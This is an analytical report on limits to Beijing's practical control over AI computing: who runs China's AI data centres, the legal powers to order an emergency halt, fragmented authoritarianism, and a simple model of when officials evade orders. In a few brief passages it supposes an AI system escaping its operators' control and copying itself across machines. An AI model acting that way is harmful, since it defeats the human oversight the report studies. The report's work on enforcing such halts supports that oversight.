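# Limits on Beijing's Practical Control over AI Computing at Home and Abroad

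## What a Chinese order to halt AI computing would have to reach

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, which companies and governments install by the thousand in data centres. China has one of the world's largest stocks of these chips, and Chinese developers rent more abroad. China's leaders might one day want to stop some or all of this computing at short notice, perhaps because an AI system was doing harm that its operators could not contain, or because Beijing had agreed to a pause with other governments. They have wide legal power to order a halt, but whether the machines would stop depends on who runs them, who knows where they are and who would check that they had stopped.

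AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train AI models and run them for users, and the data centres that house those chips. A halt order is an instruction from the central government to stop some or all of that computing in an emergency. Practical control is the ability to make the machines stop as ordered, as distinct from the legal power to issue the order.

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is about two quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, the peak speed of the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. A chip with half that peak speed counts as 0.5 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so a thousand H100e of weaker chips may be less useful for training a large model than a thousand actual H100s.

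### Who runs the machines

Three state telecoms carriers (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom) and three private companies (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) share most of China's cloud market, according to *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a survey of AI computing services by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. Cloud sales are an imperfect guide to who holds the chips, because internet companies also keep clusters solely for their own models.

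The order would also have to reach data-centre landlords, which supply buildings, power and cooling while their tenants bring the chips. CAICT names GDS and VNET as large ones.

Local governments are also involved in AI computing. CAICT describes regional platforms that pool computing from many owners and assign jobs to it, with examples in Shanghai, Hubei, Shenzhen and Sichuan. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, aims to have 100,000 "P" of AI computing at its disposal by 2027, according to Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). One P is a quadrillion operations per second, so the target is between 50,000 and 100,000 H100e, depending on whether the planners count 8-bit or 16-bit operations. The city is also backing a computing base in Xinjiang, in the far north-west, with a cluster on the scale of ten thousand chips.

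Smaller operators are a mixed group. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026), a list of sites due for energy inspection, includes four GDS data centres and a Tencent AI computing centre. It also includes three centres belonging to Baosight, the software arm of a state steel group, and several run by companies little known outside the trade.

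CAICT describes the supply of computing as scattered across owners and regions. Even at a single site, a landlord may own the building, a leasing company the chips, a cloud company the software that rents them out, and a developer the job that is running. Any of the four might receive a halt order, but they don't all have the same means of carrying it out.

### Who could give the order

The Communist Party's top leadership would make the decision, and the State Council, China's cabinet, would most likely issue the order. In the gravest emergencies, the State Council directs the response under the premier. It can set up a national command body whose orders carry the same force as the Council's own, which would be a way to bypass disputes between ministries.

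The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, reviews large projects and helps decide where big data centres go. It also oversees the national energy regulator, which matters if cutting a site's electricity is the quickest way to stop it.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees AI computing most directly. Under the Telecommunications Regulations, translated in AppInChina's *中华人民共和国电信条例 (2016修订)* (2016), it supervises the telecoms industry nationwide and leads a telecoms authority in each province. It licenses companies that operate in two or more provinces, and the provincial authorities license the rest. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits* explains that companies need such a licence to offer data-centre services to the public. Licensing may well not cover a developer that runs chips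 only for its own research, because it offers no service to the public.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees online content, algorithms and data. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the CAC became the dominant technology regulator between 2020 and 2022 and built a mandatory registry of algorithms. The CAC therefore knows the companies that make AI products, but the registry does not list chips.

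Provincial governments run the emergency command on their own territory, together with local police, fire and military units, and they check data centres' energy use. They also promote data centres, and the officials who would have to carry out a halt often have growth targets like Chongqing's to meet.

The legal basis is broad, although no provision deals specifically with halting AI computing. Telecoms licensing gives MIIT leverage over companies that sell data-centre services. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2025), whose amendments the law firm Linklaters dates to 1 January 2026, has an article on AI, but that article promotes computing power and calls for risk monitoring, and creates no power to shut systems down. The law's useful powers are in Articles 57 and 60, as translated by CSET, a research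 centre at Georgetown University. During a cybersecurity incident, authorities must require network operators to stop harm from spreading (Article 57), and the State Council may approve temporary limits on network communications in specified regions (Article 60). If such an incident causes a wider emergency, it is handled under the Emergency Response Law (Article 59), which contains the strongest powers. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) sets the text in force since 1 November 2024 beside its earlier drafts. In a natural disaster, accident or public health emergency, governments may ban the use of equipment and suspend business activity that could spread the harm (Article 73). In a "social security incident", the category for threats to public order, they may control equipment and electricity in specified areas (Article 74). If an emergency seriously disrupts the economy, the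 State Council may take whatever control measures are necessary (Article 75). Lawyers would have to fit an AI emergency into one of these categories, but that seems unlikely to delay leaders who had already decided to act.

Beijing does not appear to have ordered a halt to AI computing, and no rehearsal for one has been reported. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none has taken place, since officials could hold a drill without announcing it. The Cybersecurity Law requires regular drills for cybersecurity incidents by the CAC and the departments that protect critical information infrastructure, meaning networks whose failure would endanger the country. Those drills presumably give regulators and operators practice in contacting each other quickly. But the drills are usually meant to keep systems running, while a halt order would require operators to shut them down.

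### Four steps between the order and the machines

To halt AI computing, Chinese officials would have to locate the machines, pass the order down to their operators, get the operators to carry it out, and verify that the machines stay off. Failure at any of these steps would leave some computing running.

An order to halt AI computing could not reach chips that appear in no official record. Large sites are hard to miss. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) extends one set of energy checks to computing sites with more than 800 standard racks. Chinese statistics treat a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is about two megawatts, enough for something over a thousand H100s. Smaller sites are easier to overlook. 王 and 孙 (2026), in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*, reported for state television that MIIT wants automated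 monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provinces and at "key" computing companies by the end of 2026. Some local schemes are voluntary, and a company with something to hide would not apply. Under the Shanghai Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration's *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), for example, suppliers apply to join the city's scheduling platform and promise to report the type and scale of their computing.

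Once officials have a list, the instruction can travel by two routes. One runs from the State Council through provinces and cities to counties. The Emergency Response Law relies on this route and makes the county government responsible first, with responsibility moving upward only when the county can't cope or the emergency crosses a boundary. The other runs from MIIT through its provincial telecoms authorities to licence holders. This step fails if the order is delayed or weakened on the way, for instance by a local official who reads "AI computing" narrowly to spare a project the city has paid for. Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, finds that authority over AI is more centralised in China than in the United States but that local governments are crucial to carrying policy out, and many scholars argue that local interests weaken central orders in general. Article 95 of the Emergency Response Law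 does provide for disciplining officials who disobey orders from higher levels.

At the site, the order can fail because the operator stalls or because the company that received it lacks the necessary control over the computing. A landlord can cut the power but may not know what a tenant's chips are doing. A cloud company can suspend an account, and the developer can end the job cleanly. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a claim that stopping would destroy months of work should carry little weight.

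The written penalties are too weak to make an operator comply, so Beijing would have to rely on suspending licences, cutting off electricity, and threatening executives' careers and liberty. Under Article 98, an organisation that disobeys must correct its conduct, and it faces administrative penalties only if the consequences are serious. For related failures, such as leaving a known hazard in place until it causes an emergency, Article 96 caps fines at one million yuan (roughly $140,000). Wei's comparison shows that the 2021 draft had made that amount the minimum. A large AI cluster costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

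Verification fails if machines restart after inspectors leave or if the work moves elsewhere. Electricity readings help when a whole site is supposed to be shut down, but much less when the site also hosts ordinary computing that is allowed to continue. China's plans also make it easier to move work. CAICT describes an effort to connect public computing nationwide by 2028 so that users can find capacity and shift jobs across owners, regions and types of chip. The connected platforms would show officials more of the country's computing, but they would also help a developer whose cluster had closed quickly find another, unless the platforms enforced the halt.

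### One order, three clusters

Suppose the State Council orders all training of large models to stop within 24 hours.

In Chongqing, a computing centre backed by the city government would receive the order from officials who supervise it, know its capacity and probably helped to finance it. Its managers would have little reason to resist once the city's leaders were committed. If Chongqing's platform sends jobs to machines in Xinjiang, the city can stop sending them, but it has no authority over the data centre there. Under Article 18 of the Emergency Response Law, an emergency that crosses a boundary goes to the level of government above both sides, which for two province-level governments means the State Council. Until somebody in Beijing assigns responsibility, each side may assume the other is handling it.

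The second cluster belongs to a private internet company in Shanghai, which houses it partly in its own building and partly in leased halls. The company may receive the order separately from the CAC, the city's telecoms authority and the district government. Its engineers can stop all the training jobs within minutes because one scheduling system controls them, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they had. The order covers only training, so the chips that serve customers stay on, and a training run relabelled as customer service would draw power in much the same way. Inspectors would need the company's internal logs and someone able to read them. Article 83 lets governments demand information from companies during an emergency, so inspectors would have the right to request the logs.

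The third cluster is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, where a Chinese developer rents chips from a foreign owner. No Chinese province governs the site, and MIIT does not license it. The Emergency Response Law's duty to obey applies to organisations in the place where the emergency happens. The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks "within" the People's Republic, and a translator's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* explains that this wording excludes even Hong Kong and Macao. Linklaters reads the recent amendments as expanding the law's reach abroad, but a legal claim over conduct in Malaysia doesn't give Chinese inspectors access to the site.

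Beijing would therefore have to go through the developer's headquarters and tell its staff to end the job remotely. It could also cut the network connection under Article 60, but that might backfire, because a training run already under way in Johor needs no link to China and could be left under the control of staff outside China. Even if the developer obeyed fully, the chips would stay on and their owner could rent them to someone else, so in Johor Beijing can at best stop a Chinese company from using the machines.

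### A few developers or all AI computing

An order to a handful of named developers avoids much of this difficulty. Regulators already know the companies that train China's most capable models and can summon their executives the same day. Officials don't need a national inventory of chips, because each company knows what it uses, including what it rents in Johor. Singer and Sheehan recount how, from 2020, the authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened cybersecurity investigations into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. Given these cases, a large Chinese technology company seems very unlikely to openly defy a direct order. But the cases involved finance, competition and data, and none tested whether a company would shut down machines within hours and keep them off.

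Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so an order that stopped only the original developer would not stop other people from using copies.

A general order has to reach every operator, including those that no regulator has listed, and it needs a workable definition of AI computing. CAICT says customers use this kind of capacity for weather forecasting, film rendering, cloud gaming and identity checks at banks, among other things. Officials would want to exempt some of these uses, and operators could use any exemption to hide a training run. The economic cost would also be far higher than that of a narrower order. CAICT cites government figures showing that China's daily use of AI models exceeded 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. Leaders who halted all of that would come under pressure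 to lift the order quickly.

How complete a halt Beijing needs depends on the emergency. Missing a few hundred chips would matter little if the danger were one company's enormous training run. But if a model were already copying itself from machine to machine, those chips might be enough to keep it running.

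## The argument that local and bureaucratic interests blunt central orders

Political scientists have spent four decades explaining why provinces often don't carry out Beijing's orders as intended. The best-known theory, fragmented authoritarianism, holds that ministries and local governments bargain over central policy and reshape it to suit their own interests. If the theory holds in an emergency, some officials who received a halt order would look for ways to keep their machines running.

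### How the theory developed

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the framework in *Policy Making in China* (1988). Mertha's *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009) sums up its core claim that the agencies and regions that have to enforce a central policy bend it towards their own goals, so policy changes in small steps and through bargaining.

*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) traces the fragmentation to how the Chinese state ranks its organs. A ministry and a province hold the same rank, so neither can command the other, and a project that needs both can go ahead only if they agree. The economic reforms of the 1980s made agreement harder by giving local governments money from outside the central budget, which they could spend on their own priorities. Leaders also relied less on purges and demotions, so officials had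 less to fear from arguing. As a result, units that could block each other bargained over resources.

Lieberthal and Lampton found that power was most fragmented at the level of the ministries and provinces, and highly concentrated above and below it. If they are right, a halt order would run into the most trouble at that middle level. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, could decide quickly, and a county's Party secretary could close a local data centre quickly, but a ministry and a provincial government might spend days settling which sites the order covered.

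Mertha describes how, by 2009, journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials with a marginal role in a policy had joined the bargaining and learned to influence the outcome, largely by redescribing what was at stake. In a dispute over the Yangliuhu hydropower project at Dujiangyan, site of a 2,000-year-old irrigation system, the cultural relics authorities could take part only after opponents had turned a debate about developing China's west into one about heritage. Cloud companies and the ministries that use them could likewise try to present a halt order as a threat to hospitals or banks. But such lobbying takes time, and Mertha expected very little deviation from the official line on subjects such as Taiwan and Tibet.

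Other scholars studied lower levels of government. In a 1999 article on selective policy implementation in rural China, Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li described officials who carry out some central policies faithfully and neglect others, partly because superiors can measure some results more easily than others. In *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China*, Zhou (2010) found that local officials work together to deceive the levels above them. He uses "collusion" to mean that a local government and its immediate superior cooperate to get round a policy or an inspection from higher up.

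A township official told Zhou how local authorities prepared for provincial inspectors enforcing China's birth limits, which were then in force. Callers passed on the inspectors' route and number plate, village officials guarded the main roads, and before the team arrived the village moved out any babies born in breach of the limits. Zhou also cites a case from the Chinese media that is closer to a halt order. The national work-safety regulator ordered a township to close its small coal mines for safety violations. The township complied, but the mines reopened the day after the inspectors left. When the story came out, officials from the township up to the city denied it.

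Zhou treats much of this as organisational failure. In *How Authoritarian Rule Works*, O'Brien (2010) replied that it is closer to normal government. In this account, Beijing issues far more instructions than anyone could carry out, expects local officials to ignore many of them, and periodically raises the pressure to keep collusion within limits. If O'Brien is right, a long record of ignored orders is weak evidence that Beijing could not enforce one it cared about.

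### Why officials shirk

Chinese officials advance by meeting targets. Wu describes a system that scores them on whether they reach a goal, not on how they reach it. In one county that Zhou studied, family planning alone was scored out of 1,000 points, including 200 for meeting the birth-rate target, 130 for the chief official's personal involvement and 10 for reporting upwards. A halt order would add to existing targets for growth and investment. Unless Beijing suspended those targets, a mayor would lose points on them by switching off a new computing centre, and might instead shut part of it and report that the whole site had stopped.

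Local governments also have financial reasons to depart from central orders, though these have changed since the 1980s, when spare cash let them follow their own priorities. Zhou writes that since the mid-1990s Beijing has drawn revenue towards the centre, and many local governments are in debt and have more tasks than they can pay for. They depend on whatever income they can find, including income from the behaviour they are meant to stop. A township official explained that the office paid some twenty temporary family-planning staff out of fines, so it made sure to find two or three violations a year. A city that had borrowed to build a computing centre would have a similar reason to keep part of it earning income.

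Equal rank lets officials delay without openly disobeying. MIIT cannot order a provincial governor to act, and a province that receives different instructions from MIIT and the NDRC can reasonably ask which to follow. Paul Schroeder's chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton studies Wuhan after the city gained the budget status of a province while remaining inside Hubei. It was unclear who controlled what, and the city and province bargained constantly.

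Within a province the chain of command is clearer, but the same officials both inspect and are inspected. A county bureau might help its townships hide problems from provincial inspectors one day and inspect those townships the next. Zhou argues that this double role gives officials a shared understanding of the unwritten rules and makes collusion seem legitimate to them.

### The case against a halt order

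Applied to AI compute, the argument has four premises:

1. A halt order takes effect only if bodies below the centre carry it out.
2. Those bodies stand to lose by carrying it out.
3. The centre cannot cheaply check whether they have done so.
4. Punishment is too uncertain or too slow to outweigh what they would lose.

If all four conditions hold for a cluster, it will probably stay on despite a halt order. But they hold for only some clusters, so the argument can't show that the order would fail overall.

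Beijing needs local officials less for controlling AI compute than it did for birth limits, which it had to enforce in every village. It can deal directly with the state telecoms carriers and the large platform companies. It needs local officials mainly for data centres owned by local governments, which Wu identifies as one of the main kinds, and for small private sites, where the local government may be the only authority in regular contact with the operator.

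Local and central interests differ over how much to build and where, but they may differ much less in an emergency. A mayor who believes that an AI system is about to damage the city's power grid has a strong reason to obey Beijing. Their interests would diverge most if the danger were remote or disputed, for example if Beijing had agreed to a pause with other governments and nothing had visibly gone wrong in the mayor's city. Lieberthal and Lampton point out that leaders need fewer ways of forcing compliance when officials share their values. Mao relied heavily on shared values, but a technical argument about AI risk may not inspire the same commitment.

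The coal mines show that size and a fixed location don't guarantee compliance. The regulator knew where the mines were but had no reliable way to watch them after its inspectors left. Remote readings of electricity use could fill that gap for data centres, provided that central agencies got the readings directly rather than through local governments. Wu argues that China's central authorities always had the power to regulate local governments but lacked the capacity to do it effectively. Better information can increase that capacity. Barry Naughton's chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton found that the reforms of the 1980s gave Beijing more economic information and skill even as control over money moved to lower levels. Under the earlier planned economy, the centre had been considerably weaker than it looked because it knew so little.

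Because the written fines are so low, the threat to officials' careers matters more, and Beijing can make that threat severe. Under the "one-item veto" that Zhou describes, a serious failure in family planning cancelled everything else a local government had achieved, and its chief officials faced punishment. Joint liability extended the punishment to their supervisors. Slow enforcement is a bigger problem for Beijing than lenient punishment, because a six-month investigation will deter an official during a two-week halt only if the official already expects it.

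All four premises are most likely to hold for a smaller cluster that a local government helped finance, that needs no telecoms licence, and that sends no data directly to Beijing. They are least likely to hold for a well-known developer's large cluster.

### When an official keeps a cluster running

A simple model shows how the premises about interests, checking and penalties fit together. Let *G* be what an official gains by keeping a cluster on, *p* the probability that higher authorities detect it, and *P* the penalty the official then suffers. A purely self-interested official keeps the cluster running when

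*G* > *p* × *P*

The numbers below are invented. They measure everything in months of the official's salary, so that money, promotion and punishment sit on one scale.

Suppose that keeping the cluster on is worth 10 months' salary to the official, counting the growth target it helps to meet and the loan it helps to repay. In ordinary times the chance of detection is 10%, and the penalty is a missed promotion worth 40 months' salary. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 40 = 4 months' salary, which is less than 10, so the official keeps the cluster on. To change that decision without a harsher penalty, Beijing would have to raise the chance of detection above 25% (10 ÷ 40).

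Now suppose Beijing makes the halt an overriding priority. Inspectors arrive unannounced and central agencies watch electricity use, which raises the chance of detection to 50%. The penalty becomes dismissal and perhaps prison, equivalent to losing 200 months' salary. The expected penalty rises to 100 months' salary, ten times the gain. The break-even chance of detection falls from 25% to 5%, so the official would switch off even a fairly well-hidden cluster.

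Joint liability could weaken this result, because it gives the official's superior a reason to help hide the cluster. The superior would also suffer if it came to light. In Zhou's account, stronger incentives therefore produce more cover-up when targets are unrealistic or hard to measure. In the model, this means that the higher penalty also lowers the chance of detection. If the superior's help cut that chance to 4%, the expected penalty would be only 8 months and the cluster would stay on.

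The halt could also make cheating more profitable, because with most of the country's chips off, anyone who still had working ones could charge far more for them.

| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 10 | 10% | 40 | 4 | Stays on |
| Overriding priority | 10 | 50% | 200 | 100 | Shuts down |
| Overriding priority, superior helps to hide the cluster | 10 | 4% | 200 | 8 | Stays on |
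| Overriding priority, hard-to-find cluster | 10 | 10% | 200 | 20 | Shuts down |
| The same cluster after the gain triples | 30 | 10% | 200 | 20 | Stays on |

The same comparison applies to a company executive, whose gain might be a lead over competitors. The comparison leaves out loyalty and fear of the emergency itself, which would make people more obedient than the table suggests. It also assumes that officials know their chance of getting caught, when they would have to guess. Many would probably overestimate it in the first days after a frightening announcement from Beijing.

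### What a campaign can and can't do

The Chinese government often makes one goal an overriding priority for a short time and punishes officials who fall short. Scholars call this campaign-style enforcement, and Zhou devotes a chapter of *The Logic of Governance in China* to it as a regular mechanism of rule. Beijing would almost certainly enforce a halt order this way, as it did the 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, the closest precedent.

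Besides helping with detection and penalties, a campaign makes clear to officials which of their many targets to sacrifice, and it gives a province and a ministry a common superior who wants a result. Beijing can also put a great many people on site. In the month of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the township where Zhou did his fieldwork received dozens of inspection teams, and more than a dozen people from higher governments were there every day.

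Campaigns have only a temporary effect. In Zhou's example of a drive against piracy, different places enforce the policy in much the same way until the pressure lifts, and then the old differences return. Frequent inspections also lead local officials to put their effort into satisfying inspectors, which is easier than carrying out the policy. This might not matter much during a halt of a week or two, but for a pause of a year, Beijing would need a form of monitoring that did not depend on keeping the whole bureaucracy on alert.

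China's zero-Covid policy, which lasted until late 2022, shows that local officials may also do too much. They could lose their posts over an outbreak and ran far less risk by closing too many streets. Many went well beyond the central rules, and Beijing repeatedly told them to stop adding restrictions. Wu recounts how Alibaba and Tencent helped local governments enforce the policy with health codes, colour-coded passes in phone apps that determined who could enter public places and use public transport. The system automatically alerted local health officials when somebody broke quarantine.

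The model gives the same result for AI compute. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that inspectors would decide a halt order covers a cluster used mostly for weather forecasting. At campaign levels of detection and punishment, an official who leaves the cluster on faces an expected penalty of 0.20 × 0.50 × 200 = 20 months' salary, against a gain of 10. A cautious official would switch it off. A halt order could therefore shut down much harmless computing while missing some of its targets, and complaints about the harmless shutdowns would add to the pressure on Beijing to lift the order.

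Zero-Covid is only a partial guide, however. An infection that officials hid was likely to spread and send people to hospital, so concealment tended to fail within weeks, whereas a hidden computing cluster can go undetected for months.

### Has Xi made the theory obsolete?

Much of this literature describes China before Xi Jinping took over the Party in 2012. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Japan Forum on International Relations, 2021) reports that some scholars now argue his reforms call for an entirely new perspective.

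Two of the conditions that produced fragmentation in the 1980s have weakened. Beijing began taking back control of revenue in the 1990s. Under Xi, the Party has resumed punishing officials on a large scale through its internal investigator, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection. The commission works with a state counterpart that can hold suspects for months before any trial. An official who defied a halt order today would have much more to fear than one who argued with a ministry in 1988. The Party has also expanded its presence inside private business. Wu reports that more than 92% of large companies had a Party cell by 2023.

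But centralisation has not removed local discretion. In China Leadership Monitor's *Interview with Xueguang Zhou* (2020), the interviewer summarises Zhou as arguing that the centre holds nearly all the power, yet local governments can often deviate from its policies. China is too large and varied for Beijing to manage without allowing this. Zhou also argues that centralisation makes collusion worse, because a uniform national policy fits local conditions badly and a long chain of command gives officials more opportunities to adjust it. An order to cut power to certain buildings, though, needs much less local adjustment than a birth-rate target does.

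Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, takes a middle position. He argues that local discretion survives in sectors where growth and market incentives dominate, but that once the Party treats a technology as strategically vital, it takes vertical control and compels state bodies, industry and research institutions to comply. He puts semiconductors, advanced computing and AI in the second category. He dates the shift towards central coordination of AI to 2022, when it had become clear that local initiative was not meeting Beijing's aims.

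Bartley's evidence is mixed. He cites planning documents that promise "overall coordination", and a speech in July 2025 in which Xi attacked local governments' "reckless investment" in strategic industries. But Xi was still having to complain about local spending three years after the shift, so vertical control was far from complete. Bartley also notes that China had reached an estimated 30% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2024, against a target of 70% for 2025. That shortfall is weak evidence about whether Beijing could enforce a halt, because switching chips off doesn't require the equipment and skills needed to make advanced ones. Bartley does show that Beijing now regards AI compute as a security matter, which should make officials less inclined to treat an order about it as negotiable.

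Wu sees more fragmentation and gives companies a larger part in it. Wu uses the term "techno-federalism" for a system in which technology companies act as regulators alongside central and local authorities. Chinese companies use their influence over local governments to exploit gaps in the rules. Local priorities also differ. Shenzhen pushes for fast commercial use of AI, while the city of Beijing follows national policy more closely. Courts can also be part of the local alliance, since local governments control their budgets and judges' salaries. In 2020 a Shenzhen court upheld a copyright claim by Tencent, which is based in the city, over an article written by its software. In 2023 a Beijing court used incompatible reasoning to decide a similar question.

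The two accounts overlap on hardware. Wu also finds that the central government intervenes much more in chips than in software, and that the Party leadership can suspend or amend any local experiment. They differ most over data centres. In Wu's account, local governments play a large part in these because private companies struggle to raise enough capital to build them, and each centre typically operates under one province's rules. Wu's examples concern copyright, investment and licensing, where companies had months or years to cultivate local allies. They show that such alliances exist, but no official in them had to choose between a local company and a direct emergency order.

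I expect Bartley's account to fit the developers of the largest models, which Beijing already watches closely, and Wu's to fit a mid-sized computing centre that a city owns and a local company runs.

### From routine policy to an emergency

The theory's founders acknowledged that its evidence was narrow. Lieberthal and Lampton divide the Chinese state into six clusters: economic agencies, propaganda and education, personnel, civilian security, the military, and the Party's territorial committees. Research on fragmented authoritarianism relied overwhelmingly on studies of the economic agencies, especially decisions about large investment projects. Contributors to their volume found much less bargaining in personnel, education and the military. No scholar had enough access to say much about the security services or the territorial Party secretaries, who would probably enforce a halt order.

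Lieberthal and Lampton conclude that bargaining is more likely when tangible resources are at stake, each side needs the other, and the rules are not fixed and clear. Data centres always meet the first condition. They meet the second in ordinary times, because Beijing needs local governments to build and finance them. In an emergency, Beijing would only need them switched off, and the police or the grid company could do that if a city refused.

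How clear the rules are would depend on how Beijing drafted the order. In a chapter in the same volume on a policy of retiring older officials, Melanie Manion found that the officials in the middle treated a flexible or ambivalent policy as no policy at all. They were more likely to act when instructions were detailed and reduced their own risk. Local officials and companies would have little to interpret in an order to cut power to every computing site above two megawatts by midnight, but an order to suspend "dangerous" training would leave almost everything to their interpretation.

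Unity at the top matters just as much. Lieberthal and Lampton found that officials comply less when leaders seem tentative or divided. Leaders who agreed on the first day of an AI emergency might well disagree by the third week, once the economic cost was clear and the danger had passed or experts disagreed about it. Officials who expected a reversal would have good reason to wait for it.

The theory therefore applies more to a long halt than to its first hours. Beijing moved very fast against Ant in 2020, and a clear order from united leaders would probably shut most large sites before much bargaining could start. Resistance would build later, as inspectors left, debts fell due and the price of computing rose.

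Local interests could also do harm before Beijing issued any order. Zhou writes that local governments tried hard to cover up safety accidents or hide how serious they were. A city whose computing centre had lost control of an AI system would have the same reason to keep quiet, and Beijing might learn of the problem only after the system had spread elsewhere.

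## How local governments, state firms and private companies have followed orders on data centres

Since 2022 Beijing has told local governments where to build data centres, state-funded projects which chips to install, and private companies which chips not to buy. None of these orders required anyone to shut down a working cluster within hours, but they went to many of the officials and executives who would receive a halt order. How they responded is therefore a better guide to whether a halt order would be obeyed than the response to orders on birth limits or coal mines.

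### The rush to build in the west

In 2022 the central government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to steer new data centres from the crowded coast to the interior. At the time, 80% of China's computing was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Western sites would take energy-intensive work that could tolerate a delay, while eastern sites would keep jobs that need an instant response. The NDRC named eight hubs, but only four (Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia) are remote.

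Local governments had little reason to resist an order to build. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an analysis from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how provinces competed for data centres with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent, because new centres brought investment and improved local leaders' standing. Shaanxi was not one of the chosen hubs, but it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. The building drive succeeded on the simplest measure, total computing power. A national plan for 2021 to 2023 aimed for more than 200 exaflops (an exaflop is a quintillion operations per second), and by 2024 China had 268.

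Much of this capacity went unused. In a Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail in July 2025, four sources put utilisation at around 20 to 30%, compared with an official goal of more than 60%. Reuters counted over 100 cancelled projects in the previous 18 months, up from 11 in all of 2023.

Irene and Nick cite a similar report in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily about an AI computing centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. Servers filled less than half of its racks and ran at less than 30% of capacity, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million) a year to run. According to the newspaper, China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in late 2024 and nearly 400 more under construction or in planning.

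The evidence for a glut is good, but the individual figures are hard to interpret. "Utilisation" can mean the share of racks with servers in them or the share of time that the servers are busy, and Reuters doesn't specify which. Cancellations rose from about one a month to five or six, but state investment in these centres also rose tenfold between 2023 and 2024, from 2.4 billion to 24.7 billion yuan. A project that began during the boom may therefore have been no more likely to fail than an earlier one.

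### Defiance or eager obedience?

A local government that builds too much may still be following orders. Until 2025 Beijing was asking for more capacity, and local officials supplied it because it was the part of the goal their superiors could most easily count. They did much worse on utilisation, which depended on customers they didn't control. O'Brien and Li had seen the same pattern in villages.

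The goal was also badly designed. The NDRC argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which seemed to favour the west. But operating costs are a small part of the total cost of AI data centres. Irene and Nick cite a colleague's estimate that electricity accounts for only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt site, because chips and construction cost so much more. Distance was also a disadvantage, and many western centres missed the programme's target of cutting network delays to 20 milliseconds by 2025. A province could therefore follow the plan and still end up with a half-empty data centre.

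Shaanxi fits this explanation less well because Beijing had not chosen it as a hub. The province's officials seem to have used a national programme to justify a local ambition.

Beijing also told local governments to slow down, and their response is a better test of obedience. In early 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centres. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A source told Reuters that the NDRC would require projects to have a contract with a buyer of computing and a minimum utilisation rate. The Strategist reports that the minimum is generally 60%, and that large new data centres are barred in cities where utilisation of existing ones is below 50%.

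The early results were ambiguous. By late July 2025, according to Malay Mail, state investment for the year had reached 12.4 billion yuan, an annual pace of about 22 billion and only slightly below 2024. Most of it went to Xinjiang, which isn't one of the eight hubs. Contracts follow decisions made months earlier, so officials had probably committed much of the money before 20 March, and the spending may not have been defiance. The cancellations don't prove obedience, because about 14 of the 18 months that Reuters examined came before the cut-off, and Reuters linked the cancellations to local governments' worries about returns. Most likely the overbuilding began as eager obedience, and financial losses did at least as much as Beijing's orders to slow it.

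The glut would make owners more willing to obey a halt order, but it could also weaken the order's effect. A half-empty centre earns little, so its owner loses little by switching it off and, in the terms of the earlier model, gains little by cheating. But work from closed centres could move to spare capacity elsewhere. Suppose a province has 10,000 H100e running at 25% utilisation. All of its work would fit on 2,500 H100e, so officials could shut down 7,000 and the rest could still do all of it. In practice the work wouldn't move so easily, because the centres use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips that need different software, and a developer can't combine scattered small clusters into one large training run. Serving an existing model to users would be easier to move.

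### Steering by subsidy

Local governments built up this capacity mainly by paying for it. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined the state's role as an investor in private AI companies, as their regulator and as their customer. They found that local governments steer these companies mainly with money, including subsidies, tax relief, land rights and investment funds, and much less by command. Guizhou used cheap electricity and land to attract Tencent and Alibaba Cloud to an industrial park. Shenzhen sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year for research and the training of AI models.

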